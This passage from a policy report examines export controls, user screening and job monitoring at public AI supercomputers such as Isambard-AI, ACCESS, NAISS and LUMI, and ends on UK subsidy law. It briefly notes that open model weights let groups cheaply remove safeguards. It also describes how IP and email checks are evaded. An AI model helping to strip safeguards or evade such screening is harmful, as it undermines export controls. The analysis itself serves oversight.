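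The main argument against the exemption is that publication is irreversible. BIS made this argument about unpublished weights, warning that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model could keep its abilities permanently, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove safeguards. Both points apply at least as strongly to weights that anyone can download. Yet BIS wanted a licence for sending a strong model to one hospital in Brazil, but not for publishing the same model's weights. Most companies would not exploit this, because publishing would give away their most valuable asset, but a developer that always intended open release would face no check.

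BIS also based its decision on conditions in January 2025. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. The government said it would keep monitoring the risks. Today's open models are far more capable than those BIS assessed, so the balance it struck then is not conclusive now.

Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A government that wanted to stop a model from spreading would have to act before release, because a licence requirement cannot remove copies from thousands of computers. It would also have to persuade other countries to do the same, because an American or European licence requirement would not stop a developer in China from posting an equally strong model.

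Requiring a licence before publication would be a heavy burden for universities, which often release their models openly. A compute threshold like the one in 4E091 would spare nearly all of them, but it would miss the risk that a group fine-tunes a strong open model or removes its safeguards, which takes a small fraction of a 10,000-hour Gateway allocation. BIS's allowance for further training was far larger, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 5.6 million GPU hours on a GH200.

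A control based on dangerous abilities would fit the risk better, but it would need a reliable way to measure them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, using the holding category for newly controlled items on its control list. A university group could then test its model against those parameters before posting it. A letter like the one Anthropic received might reach the group only after others had downloaded the weights.

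## How operators screen users and projects

Operators apply most of these rules when they decide who gets an account. The checks cover each applicant's identity, name, employer and location, and the project's purpose. Operators do little of this work themselves. Most ask users to make a declaration and project leaders to vouch for their teams, so the outcome often depends on what a project leader, such as a physicist or start-up founder, knows about their colleagues.

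### Institutional identity

Every later check depends on knowing who the applicant is. UKRI's *AIRR Portal* (2025) gives applicants two ways to log in. Staff whose organisation belongs to MyAccessID, a shared login service, use their university account. Everyone else registers an email address and receives a one-time code. The university login is stronger evidence of identity because the employer normally checks people's identity when they join and closes their accounts when they leave, while the code shows only that the applicant has access to the email address.

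In the United States, researchers apply for time on NSF-funded supercomputers through the ACCESS programme. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) requires every user's email address to match the institution they name, starting in September 2025. The programme allows one ID per person, and project leaders attest that each ID on their project belongs to the person they meant to add. People without an institution, such as retired or self-employed scientists, cannot join a project.

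Checking email addresses can let through users who need closer review and reject legitimate ones. A visiting scholar may keep a working address long after going home, and a scientist with two employers can register with the address less likely to prompt scrutiny. An honest user can fail the check because their university has changed its web domain. In February 2026, ACCESS staff were still discussing how to fix mismatches between users' addresses and institutions (ACCESS, 2026).

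The University of Bristol also allows team members to have sub-accounts only if they are employees of organisations named on the UKRI award. Most British doctoral students are not employees, so a literal reading would exclude many of the people who do the computing, though Bristol presumably does not apply the rule that way.

### Sanctions lists

Governments publish lists of sanctioned people with their aliases and, where known, their dates of birth. At CSC and LUMI in Finland, the project manager "must ensure" that no member is on such a list. NAISS in Sweden asks the project leader only for "reasonable steps" and reserves the right to screen users, organisations, projects and login locations. The NAISS wording is more realistic, because a name search cannot give the certainty that the CSC and LUMI rule requires.

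Suppose a doctoral student in Leeds called Ali Hassan, born in 1999, joins a project, and a sanctions list includes a general called Hassan Aly, born in 1961. Both men are invented, but the problem is common:

1. An exact search for "Ali Hassan" finds nothing. It would also miss the general if he applied under the student's spelling.
2. Screening software that ignores word order and allows for spelling variants finds the general and raises an alert.
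3. The dates of birth are 38 years apart, which settles the matter. An operator that holds only a name, an employer and an email address has to ask the student for his.

Screening can produce many false alerts on a machine with thousands of users. Isambard-AI had more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. If software wrongly flagged 1% of 4,000 users, and one user really was on a list, about 40 of the 41 alerts would be false. The 1% is an assumption, but most alerts would be false at any realistic rate because sanctioned people are so rare among researchers.

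False alerts in sanctions screening mostly affect people whose names are common in the countries that sanctions target. If an operator froze a researcher's account for two weeks while it checked an alert, the researcher would lose about 15% of a three-month allocation. A project manager who has no training and is personally responsible for the check might leave that researcher off the team.

### Affiliation

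A person who is not on any list may still work for an organisation that is. The rules differ on how close that link must be for restrictions to apply.

NAISS excludes people affiliated with organisations under sanctions or export restrictions. CSC and LUMI exclude anyone affiliated with an organisation "operating in countries subject to sanctions". This probably means organisations based in those countries, since a literal reading would also exclude an epidemiologist at the World Health Organization, which has an office in Iran, and the staff of any company with a branch in Moscow.

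Since October 2025, ACCESS (2025) has barred users associated with any of five US government lists:

- state sponsors of terrorism
- the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations
- companies named under a 2021 executive order that stops Americans from investing in them
- companies that the Pentagon links to China's military
- foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to research security

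Most of these lists have nothing to do with computing, and ACCESS applies them because of NSF policy. The rule is also unclear about who counts as "associated with" a listed state. For Iran, the phrase might cover an Iranian citizen studying in Ohio, or only employees of the Iranian government.

Screening organisations by name produces false matches. For example, a search for "University of Science and Technology" returns both the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on the Entity List, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which is a separate institution. Missed matches usually happen because a user has not mentioned a second job, which the operator is unlikely to discover unless the user or a colleague reports it.

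Other programmes screen mainly by the institution's location. Under EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, users must be established or located in the EU or an associated country. On that wording, a Chinese-owned company registered in Frankfurt qualifies. The NAIRR Pilot requires all users to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States.

### Location at login

Location checks can be automatic. Jetstream2 (2025), a cloud system for American researchers, refuses connections from internet addresses in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. The check costs the operator almost nothing and needs no personal data beyond the address.

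Blocking users by IP address is easy to get around. A researcher in Tehran who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) in Stockholm appears to be in Sweden. This can happen without intent to deceive, since many universities tell staff to use the university's VPN when they travel, and a phone abroad often reaches the internet through its home network. An address block can also stop a researcher in Paris whose company routes its traffic through a blocked country.

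NAISS therefore bases its rule on the user's physical location and forbids using a VPN to get around it. Users must log in from a country on its allowed list, but the declaration they make when they open an account covers only territories "subject to export control or sanctions". A Swedish ecologist who logs in from a field station in Brazil breaks the location rule but probably not her declaration.

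Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities in New York, forbids remote access from a list of restricted countries. It also requires every user to be "domiciled in the US", unless its executive director approves an exception. In law, a person's domicile is their permanent home, which is not always where they live. An Indian student on a temporary visa could spend five years in Buffalo and still be domiciled in India. Empire AI probably means residence, but a project leader has to certify that each user meets the requirement as written.

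The UK restricts where projects take place. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires all projects to "be conducted in the UK". The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* required applicants to be UK-based for the whole project. Neither rule makes clear whether a researcher may check a compute job while at a conference abroad.

### Project purpose

An operator usually learns a project's purpose from its application. The *Principal Investigator's Agreement for Access to HPC resources* (2022) of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich, requires the project leader to guarantee that the project will not misuse the machine for certain kinds of research, including work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and drones, and building or running nuclear facilities.

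Unlike a general promise to obey export law, the guarantee makes users think about specific topics. But its categories are broad. A study of reactor safety falls under the operation of nuclear facilities, and software that counts sheep in drone footage falls under drones. Whether such work is allowed depends on how LRZ interprets "abusive" in the agreement.

UKRI collects the equivalent information in a section on "trusted research and innovation", its term for protecting research from theft and misuse. Expert assessors do not score this section. For Rapid Access, a member of staff from UKRI or the sponsoring department considers whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information. Rapid Access should take at most two weeks from application to access, which suits a start-up but leaves little time to investigate a foreign partner.

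Larger allocations go through a different process. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, 140 times the Gateway limit. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and UKRI checked eligibility and scope. The application form covered trusted research, but the published assessment criteria do not include the question about compliance concerns. UKRI may still ask it, and should, because a project of this size could do far more harm than a Gateway project.

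UKRI also records names differently from call to call. For its AI open access call, UKRI asked applicants to enter every user in the portal. For an AI for Science call, it asked them to enter only the project lead there and list the rest of the team in an uploaded form. An operator can screen names in a database automatically, but someone has to extract them from an uploaded form first.

### Repeat checks

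People join and leave projects, and governments add names to their lists, so a check made at the start of a project soon goes out of date. CSC and LUMI users make their declarations when they create a project, add a member or apply for more resources. These declarations cover new members but miss an existing member who takes a job at a sanctioned institute.

ACCESS users accept its rules again every twelve months, and project leaders must remove people who are no longer entitled to take part. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory, requires users to renew their agreement every year. LRZ requires users to report relevant changes to their projects without delay.

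Yearly renewal is too slow for short projects. Three-month British allocations end before any annual check would take place.

UKRI's grant terms, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, require new due diligence when the people or organisations involved change. This applies to Bristol's partners in building and running Isambard-AI, not to users' research projects, which the terms expressly exclude from their definition of the funded project. Bristol's own access terms make the user institution responsible for everyone it lets onto the machine, but don't set dates for new checks.

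### How the policies compare

| Operator or programme | Nationality | Location | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAISS, Sweden | Typically not a criterion | Login only from the EU and ten countries | User's declaration; project leader takes reasonable steps; NAISS may screen |
| CSC and LUMI, Finland | Not mentioned | No use in sanctioned countries | User's declaration; project manager checks lists |
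| Isambard-AI (University of Bristol) | Special rules for nationals of "certain countries" | Data only to and from approved locations | User institution answers due-diligence questions |
| AIRR applications (UKRI) | No published rule | Project must take place in the UK | UKRI and the department review compliance answers |
| EuroHPC JU | Eligibility depends on location | User established or located in the EU or an associated country | Operators add their own checks |
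| Empire AI, New York | Not mentioned | Domicile in the US; no login from listed countries | Project leader certifies each user |
| ACCESS, US | Not mentioned directly | Project leader in the US; collaborators may be abroad | Project leader vets members against five lists |
| NAIRR Pilot, US | US citizenship needed for a few resources | Organisation physically in the US | NAIRR Pilot rules vary by resource |
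| NLR, a DOE laboratory | Bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea, and people from Crimea | No use from the same places | NLR applies the bar; users renew yearly |

Some of these rules do not match current law. In May 2026, NAISS named Syria among the countries under comprehensive EU sanctions, although the EU had lifted its economic sanctions on Syria in May 2025. The EU kept measures against people linked to the Assad government, and restrictions on arms and on technology for internal repression. President Trump ended the main US sanctions programme on Syria by executive order on 30 June 2025.

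NAISS's separate description of US rules is easier to defend because it refers to restrictions and licensing requirements as well as embargoes, and in 2025 the United States still required licences for most listed items going to Syria. The error matters most for a Syrian university employee visiting Sweden, whom NAISS might refuse an account because of sanctions that no longer exist. A login from Damascus would break NAISS's location rule in any case.

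NLR's list, updated in February 2026, has similar problems. It still includes Sudan, although the United States ended its comprehensive sanctions on the country in 2017 and took it off the terrorism list in 2020. It names Crimea but omits the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, which the United States placed under a similar embargo in 2022. The policy also bars citizens of listed countries wherever they live, which goes further than sanctions law. US sanctions on Iran depend mainly on where people live and whom they act for, so an Iranian professor settled in Colorado could lose access even though no sanctions rule requires it.

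LUMI, in Finland, uses the phrase "countries subject to sanctions", which is unclear because the EU has about 40 sanctions regimes and many target only a few people. The EU sanctions map that LUMI recommends has entries for Tunisia and Türkiye, even though institutions there qualify for time on LUMI. LUMI could avoid the conflict by listing the countries it means.

### Trusted Research, ATAS and government advice

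British universities also have to screen people under rules that the operator does not set. UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation principles and expectations*, which cover every organisation it funds, expect institutions to examine who owns and governs a partner and whether the partner has formal ties to a foreign government or military. Checks on individuals "may also be appropriate" when a partner's staff will have physical or virtual access to the institution, and a supercomputer account is a form of virtual access.

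UKRI leaves the details to each institution and asks for stronger measures where the risk is higher. Two universities may therefore reach different decisions about the same Chinese laboratory. UKRI also commits to setting the same requirements for projects with similar risks, and to keeping its security policy consistent with its equality aims.

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is a government clearance for foreign students and researchers coming to Britain. UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation* explains that they need a certificate if their subject could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology. Citizens of some countries are exempt, including those of EU countries, the United States and Japan. The Foreign Office decides on applications, and people who need a certificate can't get a visa without it.

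ATAS is useful to an operator because officials with access to intelligence have considered the person and the research. It does not cover a collaborator who stays abroad and logs in remotely. Each certificate also applies only to a stated line of research, so one for work on battery chemistry gives no assurance about a later project on missile aerodynamics. An operator that relies on ATAS therefore has to check that the certificate matches the computing project.

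Institutions that are unsure about a partner can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team for advice. UKRI (2021) described it as a regionally based team that would help organisations protect their work from hostile activity. Its advice does not replace a licence where export law requires one.

### The inquiry into ACCESS

American politicians have worried about foreign users of university supercomputers for decades. Times Higher Education reported that after a Chinese spying scandal in the 1990s, a congressional committee recommended barring foreign students from university machines used in nuclear weapons research.

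The latest dispute began on 15 January 2026, when John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the NSF about ACCESS. His committee had searched public web pages and concluded that Chinese institutions on US restricted lists had "approved access and login credentials". These institutions included the army's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with close ties to the arms industry. Moolenaar pointed out that one ACCESS machine, at Texas A&M University, contains export-controlled Nvidia H100s. He asked the NSF to revoke the access of every listed organisation.

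A reporter searched the login page for "China" and found dozens of Chinese institutions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026). The NSF did not immediately comment.

The login page is weaker evidence of access than the letter suggests. An institution's name on the page shows that its staff can identify themselves with their home accounts, but to use a machine, a researcher abroad also needs an eligible project leader in the United States to add them to a project. That leader may not act as a front. The committee seems to have known that its evidence did not cover this step, because it asked the NSF which Chinese organisations had received computing time. Even if some had, BIS has long held that a remote session is not in itself an export.

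The letter exposed a weakness in enforcement. Three months earlier, ACCESS had barred people associated with listed organisations, but it relied on project leaders to apply the rule. It also left existing allocations in place when it introduced its email requirement in September 2025, so users who joined under the older rules may have kept their accounts.

The outcome is known mainly from the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026), published in May, which reported that the NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts at once. The NSF also introduced stricter disclosure rules for international collaborators and now requires them to certify that they have no ties to restricted organisations. It will review international users and their affiliations every six months. The committee did not give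 the number of users, their countries or whether they had run anything, so the episode proves that screening failed but not that anyone misused a machine.

*Containment Breach* (2025), a House Select Committee on China report sometimes cited in the same debate, counted about 4,350 papers published over two years in which DOE funding or support involved research relationships with Chinese organisations. It did not examine who used the department's computers. The Chinese embassy told Associated Press reporters Klepper and Tang that the committee had "no credibility to speak of" and that its members were obstructing normal scientific exchange.

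The NSF plans restrictions that go beyond computer accounts. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* describes a July 2026 letter announcing a ban on NSF-funded collaboration with organisations on several government lists. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* gave 1 October as the intended start date. The NSF had not defined collaboration, and the University of Kentucky warned that the term might include co-authorship. Kentucky's research security office offered to screen foreign partners for its researchers, who would otherwise have to search the lists themselves.

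In October 2026, Moolenaar's committee called for applying the same limits to all federal funding through a proposed law, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. According to Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*, the committee's report also discusses objections that such rules could slow research, restrict academic freedom and burden universities.

### Nationality, equality law and openness

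European export law has no general deemed-export rule, so it gives operators little reason to ask about users' nationality. The reason to ask comes mainly from US rules. The University of Cambridge's *Unfunded and Informal Research Guidance* warns that these rules can restrict sharing American technology with certain foreign nationals inside a British research team.

Nationality is easy to check from a passport, but it is a poor measure of the risk that someone will pass knowledge to a foreign government. Supporters of nationality rules correctly point out that some governments pressure their citizens abroad, directly or through relatives at home, to hand over what they know. But a nationality test misses a Canadian paid by a Chinese weapons institute and excludes an Iranian dissident who would be in danger if she went home.

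Bristol's terms refer to "special regulations" for nationals of certain countries but don't name the countries or the regulations. ATAS depends on nationality, but it controls study and research in Britain, not computer accounts. A user from Pakistan or Russia therefore cannot tell from the terms whether they may open an account.

**Equality law.** In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. Refusing someone an account for being Iranian is therefore direct race discrimination, which is unlawful even when the operator has a good reason. The Act's exception for nationality rules that follow legislation or that a minister has approved covers ATAS. It probably does not cover a condition in an American supplier's contract, because neither Parliament nor a minister imposed it.

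A British operator could therefore have to choose between breaching its supply contract and breaking equality law. Under its grant terms, UKRI also expects Bristol's approach to equality to exceed what the Act requires. The operator can usually avoid the conflict by restricting the controlled file and leaving the person's account open. For example, an Iranian member of a climate project does not need to read a supplier's controlled source code.

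Rules on affiliation or location can also discriminate indirectly if they affect some nationalities more than others. British law permits such rules if they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A ban on employees of a sanctioned missile institute would easily meet that test, but a ban on everyone who had ever studied in China probably would not.

The EU's main directive on race discrimination does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, although the EU treaties separately protect EU citizens from nationality discrimination by other member states' governments. Depending on national law, operators in Sweden and Germany may therefore be freer than Bristol to ask about non-EU citizenship.

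Nationality rules also exclude some of the researchers that public machines are meant to serve. UKRI says it aims to keep partnerships as open as possible and as secure as necessary, which is difficult to reconcile with a blanket ban on a nationality. Enforcing a ban would also require data that operators mostly do not collect. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model in July 2026 only after it introduced nationality checks. A university operator that did the same would have to collect and protect thousands of passport records.

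As a compromise, LRZ's *Declaration Export Control Regulations* (2022) has users affirm either that they are not citizens of a country under an arms embargo or that their results have no military use covered by EU export law. A Russian astronomer can therefore use the machine by affirming that his results have no such use. The declaration still uses citizenship as a substitute for destination, so a German citizen working for a Russian arms maker could truthfully sign the citizenship statement, though a separate promise not to violate any export rule would cover his case. LRZ could ask every user about military purpose instead of citizenship, which would treat users equally and match the law more closely.

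## Monitoring what runs on the machine

Screening relies on what applicants say about themselves and their projects. Once an account is open, the operator can also observe what its owner runs. Supercomputers keep detailed records, called telemetry, of every job, which is a piece of work that a user submits to run on some of the processors. Operators collect telemetry mainly to find faults, save electricity and plan purchases. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), which introduced a public set of such logs, also lists detecting policy violations as a use.

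Telemetry can show that a job looks unlike the approved project, but it cannot show who wants the result or why, and end-use controls depend on both.

### What an operator can see without opening files

Jobs pass through a scheduler, software that queues them and assigns processors. Sensors in the chips record the chips' state while a job runs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) combines scheduler records with sensor readings from Perlmutter, an American supercomputer for open science. The researchers used GPU readings taken every ten seconds for a month and matched each one to a job by time and location. Removing staff tests and very short jobs left 75,703 jobs.

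The most informative reading is the type of arithmetic a job uses. AI training mostly uses numbers shorter than the 64-bit ones in physics simulations, along with special circuits for multiplying matrices. On Perlmutter, 44% of jobs used only the 64-bit circuits. If a project approved for training a language model did nothing but 64-bit arithmetic for a week, the operator would have a reason to ask about it. But this reading would not distinguish a study of turbine blades from one of missile fins.

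| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler record | Account, job name, start and end times, number of GPUs | Whether the name is accurate, or what the job was for |
| Processor load | Type of arithmetic, and how steadily the job uses its GPUs | Which object or problem the numbers describe |
| Memory | Rough size of the model or simulation | What the model has learned |
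| Power | How hard the chips work; with fine measurement, whether they are training a model | Whether the training data are controlled |
| Programs, libraries and containers | Which software the job probably uses | What the user does with that software |
| Network traffic | Volume, time and address of a transfer | The contents of an encrypted file, or who will read it |

Odd readings usually have innocent causes, so an operator that treated every mismatch between requested and used resources as suspicious would mostly be investigating wasted capacity. Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of Perlmutter's four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs, because the machine always assigns all four GPUs in a node (one of the computers that make up the system). Of the jobs that asked for GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55% never filled more than half of it.

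### Recognising the program

Job names are a poor guide to what software is running, because users choose them freely and many are as uninformative as "my_job". Lists of loaded software modules are not much better, because people reuse old job scripts that load modules they no longer need. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a more reliable method, tried on LUMI. Its tool records the libraries that a program loads and computes a "fuzzy hash" of the program file, a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. Comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity score from 0 to 100, so staff can recognise a new version of a known program without reading the file.

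Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with the tool between December 2024 and March 2025. From file and folder names, the researchers identified all but one of the programs that the volunteers had installed themselves. They then compared the unknown program's fingerprints with the others, and these exactly matched those of a copy of ICON, a weather and climate model. The program also used a library made for a European climate project, which supported the match.

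For scientific packages like this, the program's name is a strong clue to the field of research. AI work is harder to interpret because much of it runs in Python, and the operator sees only that the Python interpreter is running. Jakobsche and colleagues addressed this by recording which Python packages each job loaded. But a package for training neural networks is the same whether the network detects tumours or tanks. Their tool also did not yet collect data inside containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs and which many AI users rely on. An operator may still know which container a job started, but the container's name is no more reliable than a job name.

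### Classifying jobs from sensor readings

Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise jobs from the readings alone. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an early public test. The team ran and labelled 3,430 jobs using 26 types of well-known neural network. Classifiers had to identify the type from about one minute of GPU readings, such as load, memory, temperature and power.

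The best accuracy was 93%, from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using a minute of data from the middle of each job. Accuracy on the first minute was at best 83%, probably because jobs begin by loading data, which looks much the same for every network. The 93% may be somewhat too high because many jobs ran on several GPUs and so produced several similar records, some of which may have been split between the training and test data.

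Two of the 26 types, SchNet and DimeNet, are networks for predicting the properties of molecules. If a classifier recognised them, an operator could infer that the user probably works on chemistry, but not whether the molecules were medicines or nerve agents.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies could roughly classify computing jobs using data they already hold for billing, and could compare the results with what customers declare. It cites a classifier that was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but warns that such results may not carry over to the largest AI jobs on working systems.

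The newest studies measure electricity more finely. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a trained model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training is recognizable because the chip updates the model's weights after each batch of data, which produces a distinct electrical pattern.

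Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of chip and probe but trained the detector only on the declared work, which was running a small language model and sitting idle. The detector flagged anything else. It caught all the ordinary training in one set of recordings and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also cites a study in which Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy across nine GPU types using the GPUs' own sensors, so a special probe may not be necessary.

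One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but if each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips had its own detector with the observed rate, the centre would get about 620 false alarms an hour. Both 2026 experiments also used a single GPU, whereas large training jobs run on hundreds.

These studies test for a violation that matters in arms control, where an operator trains a model while claiming not to. A public computing centre already expects its users to train models, so detecting training with 97% accuracy helps it little. Other classifiers are meant to reduce electricity costs. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) grouped 18 GPU programs by power use and speed, and could predict a program's power use with an average error of 4%. This grouping is suitable for managing power, but a civil and a military simulation could easily fall into the same group.

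### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Improper jobs are probably rare, so most alerts would be false, as in sanctions screening. The best published figures for a realistic example come from Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*. They trained a classifier on fingerprints of scientific programs and tested it on 2,645 program files, of which 852 belonged to programs it had never seen. It was supposed to label those "unknown". It did so for 75% of them, and 92% of its "unknown" labels were correct. The false alarm rate follows from these figures:

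- 0.75 × 852 = 639 unfamiliar files correctly flagged
- 639 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 695 files flagged in total, so about 56 were false alarms
- 56 ÷ 1,793 familiar files ≈ 3.1%

Suppose an operator applies a classifier with these error rates to 10,000 jobs, and 20 of them break its terms:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper jobs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Proper jobs | 309 | 9,671 | 9,980 |
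| Total | 324 | 9,676 | 10,000 |

Only 15 of the 324 alerts are real. The classifier labels 96.9% of all jobs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label about 99.8% correctly. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, a twentieth of its current level. If 200 of the jobs were improper instead of 20, about a third of the alerts would be real, so the same tool is much more useful for higher-risk projects.

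At 20 minutes per alert, checking all 324 would take 108 hours. Perlmutter runs 10,000 jobs in about four days, so a centre that busy would need about five full-time staff just to check alerts. Users often run the same program many times, so grouping those runs would reduce the work. In the LUMI trial, one volunteer submitted 88% of the jobs.

The example favors the classifier by assuming that improper jobs use unfamiliar programs, but someone designing a missile could use the same fluid-dynamics package as everyone else. Jakobsche and Ciorba's test files contained no malicious or illicit software, so their result measures how well the classifier detects unfamiliar programs, not how well it detects improper use.

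### Matching the project and finding controlled work

Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest comparing a program with what the user normally runs, with what others run for the same purpose, and with a list of programs that should not be on the machine. The first two comparisons test whether a job fits its project. Bristol's terms require this fit, since they allow use of the system only for the approved project and in line with the description the user gave.

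Whether a job matches its approved project and whether the work is legally controlled are separate questions. If a member of the Leeds wind-turbine project used the project's GPU hours to predict protein shapes for a friend, the job would breach the access terms but probably raise no export question. The Espoo steel group's training run would match its approved project perfectly even though 60 of its records are controlled, and load, memory and power readings would not show that they are.

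A list of forbidden programs works best for misuse that has a recognisable form. Cryptocurrency mining is the usual example. Jakobsche and Ciorba cite press reports of mining on Harvard's research computers in 2014, on a Russian nuclear laboratory's supercomputer in 2018 and on several European supercomputers that attackers hijacked in 2020. Mining programs are widely available, so an operator can collect examples. Controlled research has no standard program, and the groups that do it lawfully have good reasons not to share theirs.

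Checking jobs against their project requires no examples of forbidden work, but it does require a complete description of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the detector's description, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle. Research projects change their methods often, and each new method would set off alarms until somebody updated the description.

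### What operators may do about a job

The simplest limit is the allocation. A Gateway project that has used its 10,000 GPU hours cannot run anything more without a top-up. Perlmutter's rules also limit any single job to 48 hours. These limits restrict the scale of misuse even if nobody detects it.

The University of Bristol and NAISS give themselves further powers, each with its own condition:

| Power | Condition |
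|---|---|
| Bristol: suspend access | It seems to Bristol or UKRI that the user is breaking the terms |
| Bristol: halt a program, or halt or slow a data transfer | Necessary to protect Bristol's legitimate interests, the system, or other users' work or data |
| Bristol: close accounts | Bristol reasonably determines that there is a material breach, a security risk or a possible harm to the system or other users |
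| NAISS: suspend or end access without notice | Necessary for compliance or security |

For export control, the power to control file transfers is probably the most useful, since nobody can take back a file once it has left. Pausing a transfer for a day is a minor inconvenience to the user and gives the operator time to ask what is in the file. Halting a job can destroy days of unsaved computation without preventing an export.

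Bristol can suspend a user fairly easily, since a breach only has to "seem" to be happening. Under its terms, Bristol may discuss a suspension with the project leader, but the terms set no deadline for a decision and describe no appeal. Bristol also excludes liability for losses from withdrawing access. A start-up suspended over a false alarm would therefore have to rely on goodwill to get the lost time back.

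There is little public evidence that operators use these powers for export control reasons. When the NSF closed the accounts of ineligible ACCESS users in 2026, it based the decision on a review of who they were, not what they had run. NAISS's screening policy does not mention the content of jobs.

### Confidentiality, privacy and academic freedom

Telemetry about a named account is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart. Scheduler records show when a researcher works, including nights and weekends, and login records show where. An operator must have a legal basis for collecting these records, tell users what it collects and why, and keep no more than it needs. It cannot automatically use records collected for finding faults to police users, so an operator that plans to do both should say so from the start. Bristol tells users that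 it will use records of their activity in line with its privacy policy.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. Automatic suspension by a classifier could fall under that rule. It would also be a bad idea because there are 21 false alerts for every real one.

Researchers can protect users' privacy more easily than compliance staff can. The MIT team removed or anonymised identifying data before publishing its logs, and the LUMI trial replaced names with random numbers and included only volunteers. Compliance staff have to be able to trace activity to a person, and their checks would achieve little if users could opt out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats classifying workloads reliably while preserving customers' privacy as an unsolved problem, partly because hardware, software and algorithms keep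 changing.

The size and timing of training runs can also reveal a company's product plans. Bristol claims no rights over users' data and software, but users must provide information about both on reasonable request so that Bristol can check compliance. Bristol may also share details with UKRI, or with the authorities where they require it. A company with trade secrets should agree with Bristol on how it will answer such requests before it uploads anything.

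Monitoring can also discourage legitimate research. A job named "extremist-video-model" may belong to a group building software to detect such videos, and its members might choose a safer subject if the name alone led to questions. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom, which includes following a result in a direction the researchers did not foresee when they applied. Requiring every job to match the project description strictly would make that harder.

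Many of these problems become smaller if the operator responds to an alert with a question instead of a sanction. The project leader can often explain an unfamiliar program in one email, which tells the operator about its purpose, something sensors cannot measure. A dishonest leader could lie, but would have made a specific false statement in writing, which is better evidence than a power trace.

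## Subsidy control in the United Kingdom: pricing free GPU hours

A project can pass every check described so far and still receive more free computing than the law allows. How British subsidy law treats an award depends on whether the recipient uses the GPU hours in a business and how much the hours are worth. UKRI publishes the support ratios that cap an award, but its Gateway page doesn't give the price of a GPU hour, which is needed to apply the caps.

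### The four-part test

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, financial assistance is a subsidy only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. A public authority gives it, directly or indirectly, from public resources.
2. It gives an enterprise an economic advantage, meaning better terms than the enterprise could have got on the market.
3. It is specific, so it benefits some enterprises over others.
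4. It affects, or could affect, competition or investment within the UK, or trade or investment with other countries.

| Condition | University, open research | University, contract research | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public resources | Met | Met | Met |
| Advantage to an enterprise | Not met, because the university is not acting as an enterprise | Met | Met |
| Specific | Not relevant | Met | Met |
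| Effect on competition, trade or investment | Not relevant | Met | Met |
| Subsidy? | No | Yes | Yes |

GPU hours on Isambard-AI easily meet the public resources condition because UKRI and the government paid for the system, even though a university issues the accounts.

Suppose a university climate group uses an award of free GPU hours to train a model and publishes everything. The group sells nothing, so the university is not acting as an enterprise and the award is not a subsidy, however large it is.

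**Contract research.** Another group at the same university uses free GPU hours to analyse blade designs for a turbine manufacturer, which pays a fee. For this work the university is an enterprise, and it competes with engineering consultancies that rent their GPUs. If the university charges the manufacturer less than the market price because its computing was free, the manufacturer also gets part of the advantage.

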